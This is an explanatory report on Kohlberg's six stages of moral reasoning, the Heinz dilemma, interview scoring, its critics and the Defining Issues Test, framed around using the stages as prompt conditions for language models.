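# Kohlberg's stages of moral development and their use as prompt conditions for language models

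## Kohlberg's theory and the six stages

Kohlberg's stages of moral development are six forms of moral reasoning that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg first set out in his 1958 doctoral dissertation. The stages differ in the kind of reason a person gives for calling an act right or wrong. At the lowest stage, the reason is punishment. In the middle stages, it is what family, friends or the law expect, and at the top it is a principle that, in Kohlberg's view, every society ought to respect. Psychologists have used the stages for decades to study how children and adults think about moral problems. More recently, researchers have begun including them in instructions to language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots, so that a model answers as if it reasoned at a chosen stage.

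Writing an instruction to reason at Stage 3 requires knowledge of Kohlberg's theory. The instruction has to convey what a person at that stage considers right, why they do it, and the point of view from which they see everyone involved. The scoring guide in *EMNLP* (2025), which raters used to grade the answers of language models playing teachers, describes the stage only as "Driven by social approval and maintaining relationships." A model that received only this phrase could write warmly about friendship and still reason in a way that Kohlberg would have put at a different stage. "Be kind to your colleagues, because they will cover for you later" mentions relationships, but it is a Stage 2 argument about trading favours. "Be kind, because a school cannot run if its staff fall out" is closer to Stage 4.

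### From Piaget to the dissertation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* traces the idea that people grow into morality back to Confucius and Aristotle. Kohlberg took his version from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who told children stories about mishaps and asked who had behaved worse. In one, a boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Crain recounts in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985) that younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he had done more damage. From about age ten or eleven, children were more likely to consider what each boy had meant to do.

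Piaget concluded that children have two moralities. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014) describes the earlier one, heteronomous morality, as one-sided respect for authorities and their rules. In the later one, autonomous morality, rules come from agreement among equals, and children can weigh intentions and consequences together.

Piaget's account of moral development stopped at about age twelve. Kohlberg, then a graduate student at the University of Chicago, saw no reason why moral thinking should stop developing there when other kinds of thinking continue, so he interviewed boys aged 10, 13 and 16. Sources differ on how many. Crain gives 72, Snarey and Samuelson give 84, and Kohlberg (1968), in *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, gives 75 and says he and his colleagues revisited them every three years. He gave each boy a series of dilemmas, some taken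 from medieval works of casuistry (the branch of ethics that argues from hard cases), and asked for the reasons behind each answer. This became the Moral Judgment Interview, in which trained scorers assign stages to the reasons people give.

### Structure and content

Kohlberg's theory rests on a distinction between the structure of a moral reason and its content. Structure is the form of the reason, meaning what the speaker treats as settling the matter and how. Content is the rest of the answer, including the choice and any values or topics the speaker brings up.

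Kohlberg's 1971 lecture *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* illustrates the distinction between content and structure with two villages, one Taiwanese and one belonging to the aboriginal Atayal people. Kohlberg asked boys there about a man whose wife is starving and who cannot pay for food. In the Taiwanese village, many boys said the man should steal it because he would have to pay for an expensive funeral if his wife died. Atayal funerals were smaller, and the Atayal boys who reasoned similarly said he should steal the food because he needed his wife to cook for him. Funerals and cooking are content, and a researcher needs local knowledge to expect either. The structure is the same in both villages. These boys valued the wife's life for what it saved or brought her husband, which is Stage 2 reasoning.

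People at different stages also use the same words, which matters more for anyone who wants to recognise a stage in a piece of writing. Crain notes that people at Stage 4 often speak of a "right to life", but for them the right gets its authority from their society or religion, for instance from the Bible. If their group ranked property above life, presumably they would too. People at Stage 5 use the same phrase while trying to work out what any society ought to value, so a reader who only counts mentions of rights will miss the difference.

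The line between structure and content is partly a matter of choice. Kohlberg came to think that his first scoring manual had relied too heavily on content, and he spent the last decade of his life on a system meant to remove it. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, treat a person's conception of social institutions as part of the structure, whereas Kohlberg regarded institutions as content. Two researchers can therefore both claim to measure the structure of moral reasoning and still measure somewhat different things.

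### The six stages defined

Kohlberg grouped the stages into three levels, with two stages in each. At the preconventional level (Stages 1 and 2), people speak as isolated individuals who see rules as external to them. At the conventional level (Stages 3 and 4), they speak as members of a family, group or society and value its expectations for their own sake. At the postconventional level (Stages 5 and 6), they look for principles that would hold regardless of what their own group believes. The definitions below follow Snarey and Samuelson's fuller account and draw on Crain for more detail on the social perspectives.

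| Stage | What counts as right | Reason for doing right | Social perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Keeping rules and obeying authorities for the sake of obedience; not damaging people or property | Authorities are stronger and will punish | There is one view, that of the authorities; the speaker does not notice that other people's interests may differ |
| 2. Instrumental purpose and exchange | Following a rule when it pays; making an even trade | It serves one's own needs in a world where others have needs too | Separate individuals, each with his or her own interests, who can strike deals |
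| 3. Mutual expectations and good relations | Living up to what close people expect, or to what people in general expect of a son, sister or friend | Being a good person in one's own eyes and in the eyes of others | A third-person view that takes in both sides of a relationship |
| 4. Social system and conscience | Doing one's duty as a citizen; upholding the law except where it clashes, in extreme cases, with another fixed duty | Institutions must keep working; breaking a rule sets a bad precedent; meeting obligations brings self-respect | A member of society who looks at the system as a whole |
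| 5. Prior rights and social contract | Protecting basic rights such as life and liberty, and keeping agreements that people entered freely | It secures everyone's rights, impartial treatment and the general welfare | Someone who steps back from any existing society and asks what a good one would look like |
| 6. Universal ethical principles | Acting on principles that treat each person as an end; where a law violates them, following the principle | A rational conviction that the principles hold for everyone, and a personal commitment to them | The standpoint of each person affected, all of them free and equal |

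Stage 3 in the table involves much more than approval and relationships. The person can step outside a relationship and see it from both people's points of view, which makes trust and loyalty possible. Intentions matter at this stage, and so do roles, because people in general know and expect "what a brother should do."

The published definitions also differ. In his 1971 lecture, Kohlberg described Stage 5 in largely legal terms, with right and wrong being matters of personal opinion beyond what people have agreed on constitutionally and democratically. The later definition puts rights to life and liberty before any agreement. A model prompted with the 1971 wording could therefore reasonably produce more relativist Stage 5 answers than a model prompted with the later one.

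### Heinz's theft, argued both ways

Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns a man named Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He paid $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz borrows from everyone he knows but raises only about half the price. The druggist will neither lower the price nor wait for the rest of the money, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The dilemma is whether he should have done so. In an American survey that Kohlberg cites, 75 percent of adults said it was wrong to steal, though most of them said they might do it.

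Kohlberg had very little interest in whether people answered yes or no to a dilemma, because people can reach either answer at all or nearly all stages. Crain gives examples of both answers for Stages 1 and 2. From Stage 3 upward, most of the reported answers are on the same side, so this report's opposite answers for those stages are illustrations that fit the stage definitions.

At Stage 1, most children oppose the theft because Heinz will get punished. But a child could also support it by saying that Heinz asked first and didn't take anything big, so nobody will punish him. One boy at Stage 2 said Heinz might steal the drug because he may need his wife at home to look after the children, but might not because prison could last longer than he could stand. A child at Stage 1 takes punishment as proof that the act was wrong, while a child at Stage 2 weighs it against the benefits.

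Don, aged 13, gave a typical Stage 3 answer in favour of the theft. He said that Heinz loved his wife, the druggist was unfair, and anyone would have done the same. Someone else at Stage 3 might oppose the theft, saying that Heinz had already done all a good husband could and that his family would be ashamed if he stole. People at Stage 4 commonly oppose it, arguing that Heinz meant well but there would be chaos if everybody broke the law whenever they had a good reason. A person at Stage 4 could also support the theft by arguing that a husband takes on a solemn duty to his wife and that society depends on people keeping such duties, so Heinz should steal the drug and then give himself up to the police.

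A young man at Stage 5 told Kohlberg that life is more important than property, that Heinz should save even a stranger, and that the judge should uphold the law by punishing Heinz lightly. A Stage 5 argument against stealing the drug would be that property law is part of an agreement that protects everyone, including Heinz's wife, and that people who find it unfair can change it democratically.

Arguments for and against the theft are harder to pair at Stage 6. A person reasoning at this stage is supposed to imagine being each of the people involved without knowing which one they will turn out to be, an idea Kohlberg shared with the philosopher John Rawls, who called it the veil of ignorance. The argument goes that even the druggist would then put life before property, since he might turn out to be the wife. An argument against the theft is possible if the story is changed so that another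 patient is waiting for the same dose, because nobody behind the veil would want a husband's willingness to steal to decide who gets the drug. But Kohlberg thought that in the original story Stage 6 reasoning leads only to the conclusion that the husband should steal the drug. The rule that a person's choice does not reveal their stage can therefore be relied on for the first five stages but is doubtful for the sixth.

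Short answers can also mislead. A child at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 may both say, "It's against the law." The difference appears only when someone asks for more. The child can add nothing except that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what laws do for a society.

### What makes them stages

Kohlberg called his list of six kinds of reason a typology. He also called each kind a "stage" because he thought the list had further properties, which he adopted from Piaget.

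In Kohlberg's theory, people move through the stages in a fixed order. They may move slowly or stop for good, but they do not skip a stage. Kohlberg illustrates this with two boys' ideas about the value of a human life. At ten, Tommy would save many unimportant people rather than one important person, because together they own a lot more furniture (Stage 1). At thirteen, considering whether a doctor should end the life of a woman in pain, he says her husband could get a new wife, though it would not be quite the same (Stage 2). At sixteen, he talks about the bond between a human being and a family (Stage 3). Richard says at sixteen that life is sacred because God gave it (Stage 4), at twenty that people have equal rights because each is the centre of a world (Stage 5), and at twenty-four that a human life has inherent value whether or not any particular person values it (Stage 6).

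Two boys are little evidence, and in the first studies that followed teenagers over time, some apparently skipped a stage and others slipped back. Kohlberg then revised his scoring method and, to some extent, the stage definitions. Crain reports that with the new manual, Kohlberg and his colleagues found no skipping among 51 of the original boys, and only about 6 percent showed signs of slipping back. These results call for some caution because Kohlberg had rewritten the scoring himself. But he had worked out the new manual on seven other boys, and four further studies found much the same, with up to 15 percent slipping back in some of them.

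Kohlberg also held that each stage is an organised whole, a general way of thinking that a person applies to promises and punishments as well as to stolen drugs. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Under the revised scoring, people reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas, which is a clear tendency but leaves plenty of room for a mixture of stages. This figure is a useful benchmark for prompting, because a model that reasoned at Stage 3 in every answer would be more consistent than the people whose answers were used to define the stage.

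Finally, each stage includes the one before it and improves on it. A person at Stage 3 may excuse Heinz's theft because he had a good motive. An adult at Stage 4 still recognizes the motive but also asks what would happen if everyone with a good motive stole. When the psychologist James Rest gave adolescents arguments from different stages, they understood the lower ones but disliked them, and they preferred the highest they heard even when they did not fully understand it. If this finding is right, people understand reasoning below their own stage more easily than reasoning above it.

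Kohlberg expected his theory to hold in every culture. Snarey and Samuelson review evidence that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups, and that some postconventional reasoning appears in complex societies with developed school systems. They add that postconventional reasoning takes more forms around the world than Kohlberg's theory and scoring manual allow for.

Kohlberg's claim that people move through the stages in a fixed order has no obvious counterpart in a language model under instruction, because an experimenter can ask for Stage 5 and then Stage 2 without any development in between. An instruction can still use the theory's definition of each stage and the expectation that the reasoning at that stage is coherent.

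### Why later should mean better

Kohlberg needed a separate argument that later ways of thinking are better, since developing later does not make them so, and he had strong reasons to want one. According to the psychologist Lapsley, the Holocaust moved Kohlberg deeply, and he saw his theory as an answer both to the Nazi ethos and to a social science that had no means of opposing it. If moral beliefs are simply what a culture teaches its children, nobody has grounds to call one culture's beliefs worse than another's.

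Kohlberg set out the argument in his 1971 essay *From Is to Ought*, whose subtitle is about committing the naturalistic fallacy and getting away with it. The fallacy is usually understood as the mistake of thinking that facts alone settle what ought to be done. Crysdale (1987) examines the essay closely in *From "Is" to "Ought"*.

1. A judgement counts as moral because of its form. It says what someone ought to do regardless of what he or she happens to want, which philosophers call prescriptivity, and it applies to everyone in the same position, which they call universalizability.
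2. Judgements take on more of this form from stage to stage. A boy at Stage 2 who says that Heinz should steal the drug if he wants his wife to live has given advice that lapses as soon as Heinz stops wanting it. A duty at Stage 4 does not lapse in that way, but it depends on the laws of one society.
3. Only judgements at the highest stage have the form completely. Later stages are therefore more adequate as moral reasoning.
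4. A principle that fits the form has to settle rival claims in a way that each person could accept without knowing whose place he or she will occupy. Only principles of justice do that, so mature morality is a morality of justice.

Kohlberg was very confident about the last step. *The Moral Development of the Child* quotes him as claiming that no principle other than justice had ever met the formal test.

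The essay's title invites the objection that interviews with boys in Chicago can show how people come to reason, but not how they ought to reason. Kohlberg answered that he did not derive the second from the first. He argued that psychologists need some idea of what morality is before they can tell whether a change in a child's thinking is development, and that philosophers should know how moral thinking actually grows. In later work he put this more carefully, saying that evidence cannot prove a philosophical claim, which needs philosophical arguments, but that the two should complement each other. This position seems reasonable, though it is much weaker than the essay's title suggests.

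The philosopher William Alston, whom Crysdale quotes, raises a harder objection, that someone who judges by a principle of racial destiny issues commands just as prescriptive as someone who judges by justice. This is a serious problem given what Kohlberg wanted the theory for. Crysdale adds that a Stage 4 judgement, seen from inside Stage 4, is already fully prescriptive and already covers everyone in that person's social world. Later stages widen the group that counts as "everyone". Toward the end of his essay, Kohlberg resorts to arguing that nobody has proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice. Crysdale replies that this ignores whole traditions, including Christian ethics, which centres on love. The psychologist Carol Gilligan made a related objection about an ethic of care, and Snarey and Samuelson agree with her insofar as they do not think care reduces to justice.

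Alston seems right that form alone does not single out justice. Kohlberg's case is stronger for the more modest claim that a person at a later stage considers people and problems that a person at an earlier stage leaves out. The distinction matters when researchers describe one model's answers as "higher" than another's, because the word can mean that the answers consider more people and problems or that they are morally better, and only the second meaning depends on the disputed argument.

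### The disputed standing of Stage 6

Stage 6 is the most important stage in the philosophical argument, but it has the least evidence. In 1968 Kohlberg was already unsure whether everyone at Stage 6 had passed through Stage 5, or whether the two were alternative forms of maturity. He later stopped scoring Stage 6. According to Crain, he did so because researchers were not finding people who reasoned at that stage consistently, and because the dilemmas did not bring out the difference between it and Stage 5. The revised manual scores all postconventional answers as Stage 5, so Richard's remark about inherent value could no longer be scored as Stage 6. By 1984 Kohlberg was calling the stage an ideal that was "yet to be proven".

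In theory, Stages 5 and 6 still differ on civil disobedience. A person at Stage 5 is committed to the social contract and to changing laws by democratic means, and accepts lawbreaking only when a basic right is clearly at stake. Someone at Stage 6 considers a law binding only so far as it is just. Martin Luther King, one of Kohlberg's favourite examples, argued that people have an obligation to disobey unjust laws.

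Philosophers have also had doubts about Kohlberg's theory. Rest and colleagues point out that when Kohlberg wrote, many philosophers saw their job as finding the one principle from which all moral answers would follow, and that they never agreed on it. Stephen Toulmin and the ten others he served with on an American commission on research with human subjects could agree on specific cases, but not on the principles that justified their verdicts. If moral agreement tends to grow from cases in this way, then reasoning down from a single principle is a poor choice for the highest stage of moral development. According to *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD*, the psychologist John Gibbs went further and removed the whole postconventional level from his version of the theory because he considered it "existential" and not consistent across cultures.

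An experimenter can still write a Stage 6 instruction from the definition, but the revised manual has no criterion for scoring a response at that stage. Anyone who reports that a model reasoned at Stage 6 has to supply their own criterion.

### Terms for language models

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. The prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. In a chatbot, the prompt usually begins with the developer's instructions for the whole conversation, called the system prompt, followed by the user's messages. An experimenter can put a description of a Kohlberg stage in either the system prompt or a user message.

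A persona is a character assigned to the model in the prompt, such as a village priest or a thirteen-year-old boy. A persona can suggest a stage, but it also adds content. For example, a model playing a thirteen-year-old may start talking about homework, which reveals nothing about the structure of its reasons.

Instruction tuning is a later round of training on examples of requests and suitable responses. It leads a model to treat "reason at Stage 3" as an instruction to follow, where a model without this training might continue the sentence. Developers commonly train the model further on which answers people prefer, so it already has habits in how it discusses moral questions before an experimenter gives it a stage description, which may fit or conflict with those habits.

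A prompt condition is one version of the prompt in an experiment that compares several versions on the same tasks. For example, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares three, including a zero-shot prompt, which gives the task without worked examples, and a role-play prompt. An experiment on Kohlberg's stages might have seven conditions, one for each of the six stages and one without any mention of a stage. The dilemmas and questions stay the same, so a consistent difference between the answers can only come from the part of the prompt about the stage.

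## Interview studies: scoring the reasons people give

Kohlberg worked on his interview for nearly thirty years and spent much of that time on the scoring, because it is hard to decide which stage a person's answers about the Heinz dilemma belong to. Colby and Kohlberg (1987) published the final scoring manual for the Moral Judgment Interview in the two-volume *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*. Researchers who use the manual place a person at a stage if the reasons the person gives without help mostly match its examples for that stage.

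### From a dilemma to a list of reasons

The interview comes in three interchangeable forms, each with its own dilemmas. One form includes Heinz's theft and a sequel about Officer Brown, who knows Heinz and has to decide whether to report him. Scorers call the two values that conflict in each dilemma its issues. In the Heinz dilemma, they are life and law.

After presenting the dilemma, the interviewer asks a series of prepared questions. In the list that Centropa, a Jewish history organisation, reprints for the Heinz dilemma, the first questions are whether Heinz should steal the drug, whether stealing it is right or wrong, and whether he has a duty to steal it. The interviewer then changes the story so that Heinz doesn't love his wife, or the dying person is a stranger, or a pet is dying instead. A person who justified the theft by Heinz's love for his wife now has to say what other reasons,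 if any, support it. The interviewer later asks whether the theft is morally wrong because it is against the law, and follows with "Why or why not?"

Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, point out that the interview questions are about what a person should do, because a question about what someone would do invites a prediction. A man who says he would probably lose his nerve outside the druggist's shop has predicted his behavior without giving a moral reason.

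### From reasons to a score

Colby and Kohlberg's scoring procedure has seventeen steps, which Elm and Weber group into three blocks. The scorer breaks the interview into separate judgements, matches each one to the manual, and then combines the matches into a score. Suppose, for example, that a woman called Ruth says Heinz should steal the drug because his wife trusts him and a decent husband doesn't sit by while she dies. She adds that she doesn't like the stealing, because if people broke in wherever they thought a price was unfair, nobody could run a shop and soon nobody would have any medicine.

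In the first block, the scorer separates these two thoughts and sorts them by issue, the first under life and the second under law. For each thought, the scorer also notes the value Ruth appeals to, called the norm, and her reason for caring about that value, called the element. In the first thought, she appeals to the bond of marriage, which she cares about because of what a good husband is. In the second, she appeals to property, which she cares about because of what would happen to everyone if people ignored it.

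In the second block, the scorer looks up entries in the manual with the same issue, norm and element. Each entry describes one kind of reason at one stage, with examples and what an answer must contain to match. Ruth's remark about a decent husband fits Stage 3, and her remark about shops fits Stage 4. If she had said that a man who lets his wife die will have nobody to nurse him later, her remark would still have been about marriage, but it would have matched Stage 2.

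Scorers sort answers by content, even though the theory is about structure, so that they can compare remarks on the same topic. Once all the remarks about marriage are together, any differences between them are more likely to be differences in the kind of reason.

The third block is arithmetic. In each dilemma, the issue that the person's choice supports usually counts for three points and the other issue for two, so an interview with three dilemmas has fifteen points. If Ruth gives Stage 3 reasons for the side she chooses every time and Stage 4 reasons for the other side, Stage 3 gets nine points and Stage 4 gets six, or 60 and 40 percent. The weighted average score multiplies each stage number by its percentage and adds the results:

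weighted average score = (3 × 60) + (4 × 40) = 340

Someone who used only Stage 1 would score 100, and someone who used only Stage 5 would score 500. Scorers also give a simpler label, which includes a second stage if it has at least a quarter of the points, so Ruth's label is 3/4. With these in-between labels, the scale has nine steps from Stage 1 to Stage 5.

The average is convenient for statistics, but different mixes of stages can produce the same score. A person who used Stage 3 for 80 percent of the points and Stage 5 for the other 20 would also score 340. Someone who divided the points equally between Stages 2 and 4 would score 300, the same as someone who used only Stage 3. Reporting only averages hides these differences, whether the scores come from trained scorers or from model judges imitating them.

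Scoring this way takes training and patience. Weber found it so cumbersome that he wrote a shorter guide, which gave results close to those of the full method. He also compared two similar groups of managers, one interviewed aloud and the other answering on paper, and found no difference in their stages. This supports scoring written answers when no interviews are available, though the result may not apply to ten-year-olds, who are less used to explaining themselves on paper.

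Changes to the manual have mattered more. Rupp scored the answers of 70 adolescents with both the 1979 and the 1987 versions, and the two sets of scores correlated at .73, so one set accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (.73 squared is .53). The biggest changes were at Stage 3 and in the transition from Stage 2 to Stage 3. Two studies that used "Kohlberg's interview" may therefore disagree partly because they used different manuals.

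### Twenty years with the same boys

The main evidence that people move through the stages in order comes from the boys Kohlberg first interviewed in the 1950s. *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and colleagues, 1983) covers 58 of them over twenty years, starting when they were 10, 13 or 16. According to Simply Psychology, an educational website, the researchers interviewed them every three years, and the first interview took about two hours. The 51 mentioned earlier exclude the seven whose interviews went into the manual.

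The few drops to a lower stage between interviews are not much of a problem for the theory, because no scoring method is exact and some people will score lower the second time by chance. When Colby and colleagues interviewed people twice within a few weeks, too soon for much development, drops were more common than between interviews several years apart. This is most likely because most people had moved up enough over those years to outweigh the scoring errors.

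A textbook graph of these data, Macmillan's *Changes in Moral Reasoning from Age 10 to 24*, shows Stages 1 and 2 falling sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rises and then falls, Stage 4 keeps growing into adulthood, and Stage 5 increases but stays rare. The follow-up continued until some of the men were thirty-six, and by then Stage 4 accounted for a little over 60 percent. Stage 5 did not appear until the early twenties and never went much above 10 percent.

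These figures are the closest available to a typical human distribution across Kohlberg's stages, and they suggest that an adult who regularly reasons at Stage 5 is unusual. But the sample was small and entirely male, and it may have been better off than most. Crain describes the boys as from middle-class and lower-class families in Chicago, while Macmillan describes their background as relatively high. People with more education tend to score higher, so a different group of American men might have had a different distribution.

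### How consistent people are

Kohlberg's claim that a stage is an organised whole allows for people in transition between two neighbouring stages. His own data seem to support the claim when it is read this way. Wark (1996) notes in *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, that 91 percent of Kohlberg's participants stayed at the same stage or an adjacent one across all nine dilemmas.

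But all nine dilemmas were Kohlberg's own, and they concerned people the participants had never met. In an earlier study, Wark and the psychologist Dennis Krebs asked men and women about Kohlberg's dilemmas and about moral problems from their own lives. Kohlberg's dilemmas, and general questions such as abortion or capital punishment, drew reasoning between Stages 3 and 4 or higher. Personal problems about helping someone or being loyal drew Stage 3 reasoning. When people discussed a temptation they had faced or a wrong someone had done, their reasons were mostly at Stage 2 or between Stages 2 and 3.

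Across all the dilemmas, 85 percent of participants gave judgements that covered between three and six steps of the nine-step scale. This is weaker evidence against Kohlberg's 91 percent than it appears, because a person who covers three steps, such as Stage 2, Stage 2/3 and Stage 3, has used only two neighbouring stages. The stronger evidence is that 25 percent of participants covered five steps or more, a range at least as wide as Stage 2 to Stage 4.

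Kohlberg expected new stages to replace old ones. Wark argues that people instead keep their earlier ways of reasoning and return to them when a problem calls for them. This seems the better reading of the evidence. On this reading, an interview score shows how well a person can reason about a stranger's problem when an interviewer keeps asking why, and the same person may do much worse when deciding whether to return a borrowed book.

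### Why Stage 6 left the manual

The way the manual works helps explain why Kohlberg stopped scoring Stage 6. Each entry rests on examples, and none of the men in the twenty-year follow-up reasoned at that stage by the revised criteria. Kohlberg had based his description of Stage 6 largely on the writings of a few people with philosophical training or a record of moral leadership, such as Martin Luther King. Those writings did not give him the ordinary interview answers he needed to write scoring rules.

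The revision also lowered some earlier scores. In the 1960s, Kohlberg placed a few participants at Stage 6 partly because they talked about conscience and principle. Under the later manual, a scorer needs to know what the participant believes conscience requires and why, and many such answers scored at Stage 4. Because the scale stops at Stage 5, a very good Stage 6 argument gets the same 500 as a good argument from the social contract, so equal scores don't show that the two arguments are alike.

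### Interviews in other countries

Kohlberg claimed that the stages develop in the same order everywhere, so researchers began early on to use the interview in other countries, often changing the details to suit local life. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 such studies from 27 countries. Skipped stages and backward moves were rare. Stages 1 to 4 appeared nearly everywhere, while Stage 5 appeared in nearly all the urban samples and in none of the traditional village samples.

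One explanation is that people need Stage 5 only when they have to live with strangers under laws that someone can change. But the scorers may also have missed Stage 5 reasoning. The manual's examples came from Americans, and it has no counterpart for some postconventional reasons given elsewhere. A village leader in Papua New Guinea, for instance, said that if nobody had helped Heinz and he then stole the drug, the community had caused the problem. This answer is hard to match to an entry about what Heinz owes his wife or the law, though it may reflect considerable thought about what people in a society owe one another.

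In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries. Most of these used a shorter written test that Gibbs had helped develop. Instead of dilemmas, it gives people short prompts about matters such as keeping a promise or saving a life. They say how important each is and explain why in their own words. The review found the same general movement from reasons about power and exchange to reasons about relationships and society. Because most of the studies used a different instrument, this supports Snarey's finding more strongly than another set of interviews would have. It does not help settle the dispute about Stage 5, because Gibbs had dropped the postconventional level from his version of the theory.

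### Gilligan's charge of bias

Kohlberg built his theory from interviews with boys. In early studies that included women, women often scored at Stage 3 and men at Stage 4. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice* that the scoring was at fault. In her view, women more often see a moral problem as a question of care, and men as a question of justice. A scoring system that puts concern for relationships at Stage 3 and concern for rules and rights above it would then give women lower scores because they think differently.

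Gilligan's best-known example is a pair of eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought that he shouldn't steal it but shouldn't let his wife die either. She said that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so the couple ought to talk to the druggist and find some other way. The interviewer kept asking whether Heinz should steal, while Amy was answering a different question, what he should do. By Kohlberg's criteria, her answers scored about a full stage lower than Jake's. Gilligan thought they showed an understanding that people depend on each other and that a relationship can continue after a conflict.

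The evidence is strongly against the first part of the charge, that the interview generally places women at a lower stage. Lawrence Walker reviewed 79 studies in 1984 and found that most showed no significant difference between the sexes. Where men did score higher, they had often had more education or better jobs than the women in the same study. Wark reports that Walker returned to the subject in 1991 and again found no unqualified difference.

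The second part, that women and men approach moral problems differently, is harder to test because in much of the research people chose their own problems to discuss. In Wark and Krebs's study, five times as many women as men described a problem about helping or loyalty, and twice as many men as women described one about temptation or wrongdoing. Women gave more reasons based on care, but both sexes gave such reasons when they discussed problems about helping, and the difference disappeared when Wark and Krebs compared problems of the same type.

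For the thesis, Wark then gave 15 men and 15 women the same problems. In one, a professor expects students to repeat the professor's prejudices in exams. In another, a younger sister says a cousin has sexually abused her, and the participant has to help her without splitting the family. The third is about whether to obey one's parents' house rules or move out. A score of 100 meant a judgement was based purely on care, and 0 meant purely on justice. The type of problem had by far the largest effect on scores. Women's judgements were more care-based than men's only on the problem about parents, and nobody scored the same on all the problems. Thirty students is a small sample, but the result fits with the larger body of work. Participants of both sexes answered Kohlberg's dilemmas mainly in terms of justice, so Gilligan was right that the dilemmas draw out such talk, but she seems to have been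 wrong that care and justice reasoning reflect two kinds of people.

### Turiel and the difference between morality and convention

The psychologist Elliot Turiel objected to Kohlberg's claim that people treat what is right and what their society expects as more or less the same thing until they reach Stage 5, the start of the postconventional level. In the 1970s, he looked closely at people moving from Stage 4 to Stage 5 and could not explain the change as learning to separate the two, because much younger children could already do so.

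To test whether children distinguish morality from convention, a researcher describes something a child might do, such as hitting another child or calling a teacher by her first name, and asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it. Children as young as four tend to say that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts, but that using a teacher's first name would be fine if the teacher allowed it. According to Turiel, children learn about morality and convention side by side as separate domains, and convention does not develop into morality.

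This is a serious problem for the idea that young children see only authority and punishment, but less of one for the interview scores. A child who can tell hitting from bad manners may still struggle with Heinz's dilemma, which involves a life, property, law and the expectations of marriage. Kohlberg's stages may describe how people handle such mixtures better than they describe what people understand about simpler cases. Scorers should therefore be careful with an adult who talks at length about the law. The adult may think that the law makes things right, or may only have noticed that the dilemma involves a law. If the interviewer asks whether illegality makes the theft morally wrong, the answer helps to distinguish the two.

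### Unspoken reasons and invented ones

The main strength of the interview is that people have to produce their own reasons rather than choose from a list, so they can't pick an impressive sentence that they don't understand. Elm and Weber therefore consider producing reasons harder than recognizing them. If someone explains without prompting why a law needs the consent of the people it governs, the interviewer has good reason to think that the person understands the idea.

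People may understand more than they can say. Elm and Weber warn that the spoken interview can confuse skill in moral reasoning with skill in putting it into words. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, a page from the centre that runs the main ranking test, similarly argues against relying on interviews because much of what guides a moral judgement is tacit. A shy adolescent who says only that stealing the drug "just seems fair" might have a full Stage 5 argument in mind or none at all, but the scorer can credit only what is on the transcript. Language models mostly pose the opposite risk, because they are so fluent that a scorer may credit their reasons with more than they contain.

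The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that the reasons people give explain their judgements. In a 2001 article, he argued that most moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people work out their reasons afterwards, like a lawyer defending a client. In one of his examples, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention birth defects or emotional harm, and when the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, many drop the reason but still say it was wrong. Haidt thinks Kohlberg's interview encourages a mistaken view of morality, because people asked to explain themselves to a stranger for two hours will give a lot of reasoning, whether or not they reasoned before judging.

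Haidt's objection is strong as an account of why people make the choices they do, and the interview can't answer it, because the interviewer hears the reasons only after asking for them. But Kohlberg scored the reasons and not the choice, and Haidt's argument doesn't explain why the reasons people can give change so regularly with age. A ten-year-old who feels that Heinz did wrong will defend that intuition by citing the threat of prison, and fifteen years later the same person may cite what would happen to a society without laws. If Haidt is right, the stages describe how a person's ability to justify a judgement develops. This is a smaller claim than Kohlberg's, but the twenty-year study still supports it.

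## Ranking tests: the Defining Issues Test

In 1974 James Rest published the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which gives people ready-made considerations about a moral dilemma and asks which ones matter most. It grew out of his earlier work on which moral arguments adolescents understand and which they prefer. Test takers don't have to explain their answers, and a computer can score thousands of answer sheets. Kohlberg supported the project but, as Rest, Thoma and colleagues recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* (1997), teased Rest that getting moral development scores from ratings and rankings was like trying to turn lead into gold.

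### Why Rest gave up the interview

The DIT began as a quick substitute for a slow interview. By the 1990s Rest and his co-workers had a stronger argument for it. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) argues that people cannot observe the mental steps that lead to their judgements. In one experiment it cites, psychologists showed people irregular polygons too briefly for them to notice. The participants later preferred those shapes to new ones but could not say why. This argument is close to Haidt's objection to the interview, but Rest kept most of Kohlberg's theory and changed the task.

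Rest and his co-workers also noticed that people's interview answers tended to match the interviewer's theory. Kohlberg's participants talked like John Rawls, Gilligan's talked like feminists, and a third team's said they did not deliberate about their moral actions at all. This suggests that the interviewers may have influenced the answers, though the teams also studied different people and different problems.

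Their last argument is that the interview misses some Stage 5 reasoning, because many people who see the point of a Stage 5 argument may be unable to construct one. That seems plausible, but a ranking test lacks the interview's safeguard against people who pick sentences they don't understand.

### Taking the test

The revised test, the DIT-2, has five stories. In one, printed in *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), a rich man in an Indian village is hoarding food during a famine until the price rises. Mustaq Singh, whose family is close to starving, thinks about stealing some of it. This story replaces Heinz's dilemma, one of six stories in the original version, now called the DIT-1.

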